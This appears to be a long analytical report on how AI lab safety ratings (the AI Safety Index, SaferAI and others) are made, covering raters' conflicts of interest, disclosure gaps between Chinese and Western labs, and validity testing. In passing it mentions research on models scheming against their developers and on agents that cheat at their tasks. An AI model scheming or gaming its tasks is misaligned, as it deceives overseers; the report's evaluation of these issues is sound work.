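The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page rules out donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The institute takes no government money either. Its largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, who made a large unconditional gift in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. The institute spent $46.2 million in 2025 and did little fundraising, so it has no obvious need to please anyone to survive.

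Buterin has no role in the institute's decisions and doesn't share all its politics. He has warned that big political campaigns about AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a global backlash, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*.

Jaan Tallinn's investments are a more serious concern. Tallinn co-founded the institute and has sat on its board since it began. He also led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 (Anthropic, 2021). According to the headline of Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), Anthropic made him a billionaire. Anthropic has scored highest in all four editions of the AI Safety Index.

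The institute says Tallinn is one of five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. Its finances page mentions his past donations but not his investment in Anthropic, which is relevant when comparing Anthropic's grade with OpenAI's.

Some older grants come from the same circle of investors. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* lists, as of 2022, $1.9 million from Open Philanthropy and $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main backer, also invested in Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Tallinn is the main backer of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The two grants add up to about 5 percent of what the institute spent in 2025, so they probably matter much less than Tallinn's seat on the board.

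Tallinn's stake is a conflict of interest, but no public evidence shows that it has changed a grade. He isn't on the review panel, and he argues publicly for policies that would probably hurt his investment. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* that he told the BBC in December that AI training should halt, but that labs could keep using current models during a moratorium.

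### Its campaigns and its reviewers

The institute has campaigned on AI for years. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* mentions its open letter of early 2023, which called for a six-month pause on advanced AI research. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. In February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in the United States.

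The Future of Life Institute also uses the grades to support its case. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) announced the winter edition for the institute and quoted its president, Max Tegmark, saying that US AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". Publishing research and then arguing from it is not improper, but the institute's priorities affect what labs get credit for. In the Summer 2026 edition, the institute criticised labs for weakening their pledges to pause and urged Anthropic to restore its own. A lab whose staff sincerely believe that a unilateral pause would make the world less safe could have an excellent safety culture and still lose marks on this point.

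In November 2026 the campaigning targeted Anthropic, the Index's top lab. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) reported that Tegmark and the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, had signed a statement against the company. Tegmark called Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" in pursuing AI that can build its own successors. Aguirre wrote that its safety commitments "are not worth the blogs they are posted on".

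Four months earlier, the institute's reviewers had given those commitments a B−, the best grade of any lab. This suggests that the reviewers don't simply follow the institute's leaders, although the leaders may have held milder views in July. The next edition will be harder to interpret, because the staff who gather evidence on Anthropic will know that their leaders have condemned the company. If Anthropic's grade falls, an evaluator should compare the old and new evidence sheets to see whether its record got worse.

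A signature doesn't always reveal the signer's viewpoint. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the signatories include Beff Jezos, a leading figure in a movement that wants faster AI development. He and Tegmark presumably object to Anthropic for very different reasons.

The institute chose its seven reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". None of their published biographies lists a job at a rated lab. Several do have strong public positions:

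- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed the superintelligence statement. He is quoted in Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.
- Sneha Revanur founded and leads Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation.
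- David Krueger, a machine learning researcher in Montreal, founded the nonprofit Evitable and initiated the Center for AI Safety's public statement on AI risk.

These are viewpoints, and the institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments". Anyone who knows enough to grade a lab's plans for superhuman AI probably has an opinion about the technology. But the panel doesn't seem to include a prominent sceptic of catastrophic risk, so readers can't tell from the grades whether a sceptic would interpret the same evidence differently.

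The institute gave $26.7 million in grants in 2025, and an evaluator should check whether any went to a reviewer's organisation. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, regularly advises industry leaders, according to his biography, so the evaluator should also ask whether any rated lab pays him.

### Two contested indicators

Two of the ten indicators on information sharing give labs credit for cooperating with the institute itself, one for answering its questionnaire and the other for endorsing the superintelligence statement.

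The institute's role in that statement is easy to establish. Hardin's press release says that the institute launched the initiative, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes it as the organiser. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists an institute email address for press enquiries. Yet the indicator's definition calls the statement "an open letter, endorsed by a broad coalition" and doesn't mention that the institute organised it. Someone reading the grades might not know this, even if a reviewer does.

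Z.ai benefits most from the two indicators. It answered the questionnaire, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed the statement. Six current employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI had signed, but no corporate leader at those three labs had. The evidence sheet lists no signatures from the other five labs.

An evaluator can test how much this matters by removing the two indicators and recalculating the scores. Suppose the reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, and that a lab got an A (4.0) for answering the questionnaire, an A for its chief executive's signature, and an F (0) otherwise. If *D* is the lab's published score for information sharing and *s* is the sum of its marks on the two contested indicators, removing them changes its overall score by

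(2*D* − *s*) / 48.

The 48 is the eight remaining indicators multiplied by the six domains. For Z.ai, *D* is about 1.0 and *s* is 8, so the change is −6/48, or about −0.13.

The reviewers' real weights are unknown, so the table also shows scores without the information sharing domain, which removes the contested indicators whatever their weight. The last column leaves out the existential safety domain instead. The institute included that domain even though, as it acknowledges, leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover it. All the recalculated scores treat each published letter grade as its exact numerical value.

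| Lab | Published score | Without the two indicators | Without information sharing | Without existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 2.48 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.04 | 1.87 | 2.21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.29 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
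| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Removing the two indicators swaps Z.ai and Alibaba, which were only 0.01 apart, and changes nothing else in the order. Removing either domain leaves the order as it was. (A letter covers a range of averages, so Z.ai and Alibaba could also swap in the last two columns, but no other pair could.)

The institute's focus on existential risk makes the grades harsher. Without that domain, Anthropic's C+ would become a B−. But an evaluator who compares rankings can ignore harshness that affects every lab, so these choices are a minor problem for testing a culture instrument. They matter more to someone using the letter grades to decide whether a lab is safe enough.

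This arithmetic can't remove every effect of the questionnaire, because the answers are also evidence for other indicators. A stricter test would have new graders score the labs from evidence sheets without the questionnaire answers.

### SaferAI and G42

SaferAI's funding is harder to check. According to a grant page on Manifund, a platform where grant-makers explain their decisions publicly, SaferAI can't publish a full list of its funders. It has disclosed only that they include institutions and private donors from "the wider AI safety space". Several early investors in Anthropic also give to AI safety, so an evaluator should ask SaferAI privately whether any of its funders owns part of a lab it rates.

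The grant-maker on that page, Adam Gleave, runs FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the AI Security Leaderboard. He gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000 and declared no significant relationship with its team. One of SaferAI's advisers, Cornelia Kutterer, used to be senior director of EU government affairs at Microsoft, one of the companies SaferAI has scored. A former job is a weaker tie than a current one, but SaferAI should still say whether she has any part in the ratings.

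SaferAI's clearest conflict of interest, which it disclosed, is that it helped G42 write its safety framework and then rated that framework. It gave the framework the third-highest score of twelve, just ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's.

Favouritism may explain why G42 did well, since people may go easy on a document that their colleagues worked on. But G42 could also have done well because SaferAI's advice reflected the same ideas as its scoring criteria. The score would then be accurate, but it would mainly show that G42 had taken the advice. Neither explanation fits G42's 0 percent for risk culture very well. A scorer doing G42 a favour would probably have found something to credit, and an adviser working from the criteria would probably have suggested a sentence or two on the subject.

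To test for favouritism, the evaluator could have two scorers with no link to SaferAI rate the frameworks of G42, Meta and Google DeepMind with the company names removed. If G42 dropped below the other two, favouritism would be a plausible reason. If it stayed third, its framework might be good, or SaferAI might have coached G42 well, and rescoring the text could not show which. Asking G42's staff whether they know about the promised reporting channels would be more informative.

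G42 isn't in the AI Safety Index, so this tie can't affect a comparison between the two ratings. An evaluator whose instrument covers G42 should run the comparison with and without G42. It would also help to know whether G42 paid for SaferAI's advice and, if so, how much.

### The Midas Project and AI Lab Watch

The Midas Project, which tracks the Seoul commitments, is openly a watchdog and has campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. This could influence which broken promises it notices. The basic entries in its tracker are easy to verify, so they leave little room for bias. Its judgements about whether a framework is good enough need more care, and the evaluator should have someone else repeat them. The evaluator should also check its funding, as with any other nonprofit, including whether any donor has a stake in a rival lab.

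AI Lab Watch was one person's project, so the check is to ask Zach Stein-Perlman whether he held shares in any lab, who paid him while he worked on it, and whether he hoped to work at a lab or was close to people who worked at one. His viewpoint is clear from the site, which gave 21 percent of its weight to preventing models from scheming against their developers. The weights are public, so a reader who cares less about scheming can change them and recalculate.

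### What labs object to, and what the raters answer

Labs have mostly complained that the grades leave things out. Mistral, for example, objected that the Index penalises labs whose customers control the safeguards. After the July 2025 edition, Google DeepMind told the *Guardian* that the ratings didn't take all its safety work into account. When Reuters asked xAI about the December 2025 edition, it received the reply "Legacy media lies", which looked automated.

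In 2025, during its legal fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Midas Project and Encode. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who owns a rival lab, was backing them. Both groups denied taking money from Musk and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate its critics.

Encode's founder, Revanur, grades OpenAI, which has subpoenaed her organisation. She has no known financial interest in the result, but most people would say a judge in the same position had a conflict of interest. The institute could ask her not to grade OpenAI, or it could publish OpenAI's score with and without her grades.

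Dina notes that some critics see dire predictions about AI as product hype. Those critics would presumably object to the Index's indicator on whether a lab's leaders acknowledge catastrophic risks, because they would see it as giving credit for marketing.

The institute answers such doubts by pointing to its independent reviewers, its published evidence and its refusal of company money. The published evidence is the best answer, because critics can check the grades against it. The reviewers are independent of the labs, but the institute picks both them and the indicators. Refusing company money prevents the problem that S&P's switch revealed, but it doesn't deal with a director's investments or a reviewer's quarrel with a lab.

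The leading labs' behaviour suggests that most of them take the Index seriously. In *It's 'kind of jarring'*, Kulp (2025) reported Tegmark's view that the industry had begun to take it more seriously, and Meta has since answered the Index's questionnaire.

### Testing for bias

If one hostile reviewer out of five marked OpenAI a full letter grade too low in all six domains, its overall score would fall by 0.2, not enough to put it behind Google DeepMind. An outlook shared across the panel could distort the scores much more, because averaging doesn't cancel an error that everyone makes.

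The institute could check for this by recalculating the ranking several times, leaving out a different reviewer each time. It would have to publish only the rankings, because anyone with the exact scores could work out each reviewer's grades by subtraction.

To test whether the raters' shared outlook affects their ratings, an evaluator needs a second panel with a different outlook. One panel might support a ban on superintelligence and the other might think the extinction risk is exaggerated, with both reading the same evidence. Suppose the first panel gives Lab A 2.5 and Lab B 2.0, and the second gives them 3.2 and 2.7. The second panel is more generous, but both put Lab A ahead by 0.5, so outlook hasn't affected the comparison. If the second panel instead gave Lab A 2.7 and Lab B 3.2, the ranking would depend on which panel the evaluator asked.

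The evidence on reporting culture would suit this test particularly well. A reviewer who fears extinction from AI may see a safety researcher's resignation as a warning about the lab's culture, while a sceptic may see it as an honest disagreement about how dangerous AI is. If the panels disagree mainly about resignations, that is another reason to report results with and without the resignation evidence.

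Testing whether a rater favours labs it has ties to is harder. Anthropic ranks first in the Index, but it also ranked first in SaferAI's study and on AI Lab Watch, and neither of those raters has Tallinn on its board. So Anthropic's high rank in the Index isn't unusual. The agreement is less reassuring, though, because these raters share evidence and some may share donors.

The bond study had a big advantage because S&P changed how it was paid while Moody's didn't, and both rated the same bonds before and after the change. The same comparison can't be made for Anthropic and the Index, because Tallinn invested three years before the first edition. But ties will change. If a director sells a stake, a lab starts paying a reviewer or SaferAI advises another company on its framework, an evaluator can check whether the lab's grade from that rater moves relative to its grade from a rater whose ties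 stayed the same. This requires raters to publish their ties and the dates when they begin and end.

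## Comparing Chinese and Western labs that disclose different things

Even a rater with no ties to any lab can misjudge one that publishes little. In July 2026 the three Chinese labs in the AI Safety Index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, came fifth, sixth and eighth out of nine. A low grade for one of them could mean that it takes few precautions, that it doesn't disclose its precautions, or that it reports to a regulator what a Western lab would put on its website. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

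Labs differ in what they publish, and this disclosure gap can be mistaken for a difference in what they do. It affects measures of safety culture based on public documents as much as it affects outside ratings.

### What Chinese labs tell the state

Chinese labs work under several kinds of rules, which the institute summarises for its reviewers.

| Kind of rule | What a lab does | What happens if it doesn't |
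|---|---|---|
| National laws and regulations, such as the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI | Files its algorithms, passes a security assessment before launch, labels AI-generated content, and reports unlawful content and user misuse | Fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, suspension, or removal from app stores |
| Recommended national standards, such as GB/T 45654-2025 | Follows a detailed method for the security assessment | No separate penalty, but regulators use the standard to judge compliance with the law |
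| Draft rules and standards | Often complies early | No penalty |
| Policy guidance, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework | Aligns itself with the state's priorities | Possible loss of subsidies, pilot projects or goodwill |

Much of the information these rules produce goes to the government. California's SB 53, by contrast, makes large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. So a Chinese lab and a Californian lab could both fully obey the law and leave very different public records.

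For all three Chinese labs, the Index's evidence sheet on incident reporting has the same two paragraphs about their legal duty to report unlawful content and misuse. These paragraphs describe Chinese law and don't show how any of the labs behaves. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of an incident. On paper the Chinese labs have the stronger duty, although SB 53 now requires OpenAI to report a critical safety incident within 15 days.

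But the Chinese duties mostly concern content. According to the institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly covers the catastrophic risks of frontier models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that the revised Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements. Some newer documents are not binding, such as the ethics and safety guidelines that TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, released in May 2026. The World Internet Conference (2026) describes them as a "principle-based and reference technical document". China also has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers. A reviewer who gave Chinese labs full credit for obeying the law would therefore learn little about how they handle dangerous capabilities, and less about whether their engineers can object to a launch.

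### How reviewers count legal duties

The institute gives reviewers this legal background but lets each of them decide how to weigh it, as they do with the indicators. It says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep voluntary promises, which are common in the United States, or to follow draft laws and standards that aren't yet in force, which are common in China.

The panel's published comments suggest its view has shifted. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers had commended several practices that Chinese rules required. In July 2026, it said the Chinese labs' ratings "largely" reflected their regulatory environment rather than independent leadership on safety, and it criticised deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of existential risk. All three Chinese labs' grades for information sharing fell between the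 two editions. Stricter marking could be part of the reason, since Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades there also fell by one step.

An evaluator who recruits new graders can avoid this ambiguity by asking for two marks, one that credits practices the law requires and one that doesn't. The second is probably a better measure of culture, because a lab that fears losing its licence will file its paperwork whatever its staff believe. The same applies to an American lab that publishes a framework because SB 53 requires it.

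### How silence becomes a zero

The Index's scores for whistleblowing policies show how much the treatment of missing information matters. The institute rates each lab from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether staff can report anonymously and whether the company must acknowledge a report within seven days. The items fall into five groups. The published averages match a plain average of the five group averages:

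S = (G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + G₄ + G₅) / 5.

The institute gave a 0 where it had no information, so DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0.0. Google had not published a whistleblowing policy but scored 5.6, almost as much as Anthropic. It has a public code of conduct, and it had described its internal policies in the institute's survey.

In 2026, Google and Z.ai both chose "No changes since last year", which skipped the whistleblowing questions. The year before, Google had answered them in detail and Z.ai had chosen "Prefer not to answer". So the same answer led to 5.6 for Google and nothing for Z.ai, which may have a good whistleblowing policy, a bad one or none.

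The table shows the results under other rules. A zero counts as missing unless the lab has published its full policy. "Left out" averages only the remaining items and skips any group with no items left. The range runs from the result if every missing item scores 0 to the result if every missing item scores 10.

| Lab | Published average | Recalculated from the items | Items with information | Missing items left out | Range |
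|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 5.7 | 29 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 5.4 | 29 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Google | 5.6 | 5.8 | 20 | 8.5 | 5.8–9.0 |
| Meta | 4.7 | 4.7 | 16 | 8.6 | 4.7–9.4 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.2 | 8 | 5.1 | 1.2–8.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.4 | 0.5–8.8 |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.1–9.6 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | No score | 0–10 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | No score | 0–10 |

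Three of the published averages don't match their item scores. For example, Google's four items on AI safety all score 10, but the group's average is listed as 9. Correcting this puts Google ahead of Anthropic by a tiny margin, so the highest score for whistleblowing policy goes to a lab whose policy the public can't read.

Leaving out missing items rewards secrecy, even though it looks fairer than counting them as zeros. A lab that knew about this rule would disclose only its best provisions. Under the rule, Google and Meta move about three points ahead of Anthropic and OpenAI, mainly because Anthropic and OpenAI have published their policies and outsiders can see everything those policies lack. xAI nearly catches up with OpenAI based on eight items.

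The range is more honest. If *m* of the *n* items in a group are missing, the group's average could be up to 10*m*/*n* higher, and each group counts for a fifth of the total. The width of the range is therefore

2 × (m₁/n₁ + m₂/n₂ + m₃/n₃ + m₄/n₄ + m₅/n₅).

For Google this is 2 × (2/8 + 1/7 + 1/5 + 5/5 + 0/4) ≈ 3.2. The largest term, 5/5, comes from the group of items on governing the whistleblowing system, such as staff training and independent certification. Google has zeros on all five items, but none of the survey's 16 whistleblowing questions covers them.

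An evaluator can make such wide ranges more useful by narrowing them where the evidence allows. In the 2025 survey, xAI said that its policy set no deadlines, named no specific forms of retaliation and covered only breaches of law. Treating xAI's zeros on the five matching items as real lowers its ceiling from 8.8 to 6.7. For Z.ai, the evaluator could assume that it would score no higher on each missing item than the best-scoring lab did, which lowers its ceiling from 10 to 7.8. Z.ai could still have a better policy than Anthropic, though few people would expect it to.

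Some of the remaining zeros are doubtful too. Google said in the 2025 survey that it acknowledges reports within seven days, yet it scores 0 on that item in 2026, and the sheet gives no reason. Anthropic told the institute that it also has a broader internal whistleblowing policy, so even some of its zeros may be for provisions that exist but that outsiders can't see.

### Is the gap national?

The evaluator could also compare only the labs that answered the whistleblowing questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have done so in the last two editions. The published averages of these five labs have a mean of 4.5, compared with 2.6 for all nine labs and 0.2 for the three Chinese ones.

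All five of the Index's American labs answered and no Chinese lab did, so no statistical adjustment to these scores can separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of not answering. An evaluator would learn more from one detailed answer from a Chinese lab than from any reanalysis of the existing scores.

Mistral is the best evidence that nationality doesn't fully explain the differences between labs. The French lab didn't answer the survey, and its published score is 0.5, the same as Alibaba's. Mistral states that it has a formal whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, so many of its zeros may be for provisions that exist but that nobody outside the company has read. Like Z.ai, it has signed the Seoul commitments but hasn't published a safety framework. xAI discloses little for an American lab and would have scored lower if the institute hadn't carried over its 2025 answers.

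The type of evidence also matters. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, the domain that relies most on tests of the models themselves, but worse on governance, which relies on documents and press reports. Meta lost marks on current harms for incidents involving children, so the type of evidence may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone can test a model, whatever its maker discloses. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral release model weights that outside researchers can study directly, and DeepSeek has also released checkpoints from partway through training. OpenAI and Anthropic publish far more about their procedures but keep the weights of their best models private. Open weights are valuable to safety researchers but reveal almost nothing about a lab's culture.

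### Labs with nothing on record

The opposite error is to treat missing information as evidence of good practice. An instrument that took points off for each recorded case of retaliation would give a perfect score to DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which have none on record. In an instrument with both policy and retaliation items, missing information would lower a lab's policy score and raise its retaliation score, so the total would depend on how many items of each kind the instrument had.

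The number of recorded cases depends on how many occur and how many become public:

recorded cases = actual cases × share that become public.

Suppose Lab A retaliates against ten people and four of the cases reach the press. Lab B retaliates against twenty, but only one case becomes public. A count of public cases would make Lab B look four times better than Lab A, even though it retaliated against twice as many people.

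There are reasons to expect a smaller share of cases to become public in China. Employees there lack the legal protection that SB 53 gives to people who report catastrophic risks at Californian labs. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain individual companies and scientists. Alibaba's one recorded case became public only because an employee's post about a sexual assault spread through the company's intranet and Chinese social media, after internal complaints had failed. Alibaba later dismissed her and ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally.

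Evidence from staff doesn't fill the gap either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's anonymous survey, the main outside survey of lab employees, invites staff at six companies, all of them American or American-owned. It therefore leaves out the labs with the least public information.

The evaluator should record "no known cases" separately from "no cases", and use "no cases" only when someone with access to internal records has checked. If a lab has no free press covering it and no protected channel for staff to raise concerns, the evaluator should not treat the number of public cases as evidence for or against the lab's safety culture.

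### What Chinese labs promise

Labs sometimes appear not to disclose something because people looked for it in the wrong place. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Z.ai was the only Chinese frontier company to sign the Seoul commitments in 2024. The Index therefore lists DeepSeek and Alibaba as "Not Signed" on that indicator.

In December 2024, however, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released its own commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that 17 Chinese companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, and that the text closely mirrors the Seoul commitments. A summary of the alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists safety teams, rigorous model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, greater transparency and safety research. A tracker covering only the Seoul summit would miss these commitments.

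A second set followed in 2025. In CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, members of a Chinese network of AI safety institutions promise to regulate themselves and accept public scrutiny. The Index's sheet on safety frameworks mentions this document, but one reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference". The wording partly supports that view. The Seoul commitments ask a lab to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, while the Chinese text asks for "realistic safety risk baselines".

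It is harder to tell whether the signatories have kept these promises. A reader claimed in a comment on the AI Frontiers article that DeepSeek and other companies used a website run by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, to disclose in July 2025 how they had carried out the promises. The comment is unverified and therefore weak evidence, but a grader who reads Chinese could check the website in an afternoon.

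### What Chinese labs publish and do

Disclosures required by stock market rules are another source. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* points out that the listing documents of Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, give outsiders a new view of how the companies describe safety internally. The Index also bases Alibaba's whistleblowing score solely on a filing, a code of ethics that the company gave the US financial regulator in 2014. A listing document is more useful than a press release because a company can face penalties for misleading investors, but it is still the company's own account.

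The Index also leaves out anything that happened after it stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, has since covered a staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work on agents that cheat at their tasks, and limits on cyberattack capabilities in the Kimi models. In September, TC260 released version 3.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 2.0 already covered loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, although it wasn't binding. A national framework can't replace a lab's own, because readers can't learn from it who inside DeepSeek could stop a launch.

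Some of the recent evidence is unfavourable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. The same think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority for governance because it considered the risk unlikely to materialise in the near term. In early 2026, Concordia AI's own monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. Better disclosure might therefore raise some Chinese labs' grades and confirm that others deserve low ones.

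State-backed testing could eventually provide a better comparison. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invites Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments. But if registration is voluntary, companies that expect to do badly can stay away. An evaluator using the results should find out which companies registered and whether CAICT publishes the failures.

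### Whether a question means the same thing in both places

A staff survey would avoid most of these problems with public evidence, but two labs' scores are comparable only if their staff understand the questions and use the answer scale in the same way. Psychologists call this condition measurement invariance.

An obvious risk is that staff at Chinese and Western labs will answer survey questions honestly but take "safety" to mean different things. The title of CnAISDA's framework uses a single Chinese word, *anquan*, where the English version has "security and safety". If a survey asks whether safety takes priority over release dates, an engineer in California may think of dangerous capabilities, while an engineer in Hangzhou may think of the security assessment that a model has to pass before launch, and may agree strongly because nobody can skip it.

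A simple model shows what can go wrong. Suppose that each person's answer depends on the lab's true culture:

answer = a + b × culture + noise.

Here *a* is how high people tend to answer regardless of safety culture, and *b* is how strongly their answers respond to it. Two labs might both have a true safety culture of 5 on a seven-point scale, with *b* equal to 1 at each. At the first lab *a* is 0, so the average answer is 5. At the second, *a* is 1 because staff are thinking of compulsory content checks, so the average is 6 and the lab looks better even though its safety culture is the same. If *b* also differs between labs, changes over time aren't comparable either. With *b* at 0.5, a two-point improvement in safety culture would raise the average answer by only one point.

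Researchers test for this in stages, using the individual answers from each group. They check whether the same questions cluster together in both groups, then whether each question has the same *b* in both, then whether it has the same *a*. Two labs' averages are comparable only if all three conditions hold. The test depends on the number of respondents, not labs, so a few hundred from each country might be enough. If only some questions fail, the evaluator can compare the labs on the rest and report which ones failed.

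In earlier research, answers to Zohar's safety climate questionnaire formed eight clusters in Israel but only three in the United States, which is a reason to run the test. Differences between the factories or the statistical methods could also explain this. But if the questions don't cluster in the same way, a score for "management attitudes" in one country has no clear equivalent in the other. The problem could be worse for Chinese and Western labs, because their countries may differ more than Israel and the United States do, and an engineer criticising a nationally important company in China has far more to fear from a survey than either group of workers did.

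More specific questions can prevent some of these problems. "Has a concern about dangerous capabilities delayed a release in the past twelve months?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Is safety a priority?" The evaluator should have one person translate the survey into Chinese and another translate it back, then ask a few engineers in each country what they think each question means.

It also helps to have everyone rate the same invented lab. For example, a manager at that lab might delay a release after an engineer objects, and the engineer might later get a smaller bonus. If Chinese staff rate the invented lab's culture one point higher than American staff do, a one-point gap between their ratings of their own labs may reflect only how they use the scale. This works only if people trust that their answers are anonymous, and the evaluator would have to establish that trust separately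 in each country.

### Rules for comparing

Disclosure should have its own column in the results and never count towards the culture score. For whistleblowing, the column could give the number of items for which there is any information, which ranges from 0 for DeepSeek and Z.ai to 29 for Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers who value openness can then judge it separately, and a broader measure such as the Foundation Model Transparency Index can show whether the same labs are secretive about other things.

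The evaluator should then compare labs that disclose similar amounts before comparing anyone else.

| What the lab discloses about whistleblowing | Labs | What an evaluator can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Its full policy | Anthropic, OpenAI | Scores, item by item |
| Survey answers about a private policy | Google, Meta, xAI | Ranges, and single items that all three answered |
| Fragments | Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | Almost nothing, with six items and two |
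| Nothing | DeepSeek, Z.ai | Nothing |

If a culture instrument agrees with the Index across all nine labs but not among labs with similar disclosure, the agreement probably reflects how much the labs disclose. The groups are far too small for a correlation to confirm this, so the evaluator should look at specific items, such as whether staff know about an anonymous channel that both Anthropic's policy and the Index mention.

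At least two graders, working separately, should read Chinese well enough to search company websites, stock listing documents, court records and the local press. The Index's panel includes Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, but the Index doesn't list which domains each reviewer graded. Experts who know Chinese labs well may also have ties to them or to the government, and the evaluator should ask about those ties, as with any other rater.

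Labs can be ranked only if their ranges don't overlap. On the whistleblowing items, Z.ai's range of 0 to 10 overlaps with every other lab's, so ranking Z.ai isn't justified. Comparing Chinese and American averages isn't justified either, at least until some Chinese labs answer the questions. For staff surveys, the evaluator shouldn't compare averages across countries unless enough questions pass the invariance test. When a comparison doesn't meet these conditions, the table should say "not comparable" instead of giving a score, because many people will read a blank as a zero.

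## Testing whether ratings agree for the right reasons

The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks have five labs in common: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their overall scores rank these labs in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The ratings could agree because both identify the safer labs, in which case either might make a good criterion for a culture instrument, or because both give higher scores to labs with good reputations. An evaluator can test these explanations by splitting each rating into separate qualities. If the raters are judging what they claim to judge, one rater's governance scores should match the other's governance scores more closely than they match any other scores.

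### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

The standard way to check this comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. Every score, they point out, reflects both a quality (a "trait") and the method someone used to measure it. With only one quality or only one method, nobody can separate the two influences. They therefore measure at least two qualities, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table. The table contains four kinds of correlation:

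- **Same quality, same method.** This is the measure's reliability.
- **Same quality, different methods.** Campbell and Fiske call these the validity values.
- **Different qualities, same method.** High values here suggest that the method is influencing the scores, for example through a halo effect.
- **Different qualities, different methods.** These should be the lowest in the table, because the two measures have nothing obvious in common.

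They then set four conditions. First, the validity values should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, they should be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by different methods. Third, they should be higher than the correlations between different qualities measured by the same method. Fourth, the qualities should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. For example, if courtesy correlates more strongly with honesty than with poise in one set of ratings, it should do so in the others.

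In a study by Mayo, which Campbell and Fiske reprint, for example, peers rated the intelligence and effort of 166 people. Mayo also had an objective measure of each trait. The validity values are in bold, and the reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Peers: intelligence | Peers: effort | Objective: intelligence | Objective: effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers: intelligence | (.85) | | | |
| Peers: effort | .66 | (.84) | | |
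| Objective: intelligence | **.46** | .29 | not given | |
| Objective: effort | .46 | **.40** | .10 | not given |

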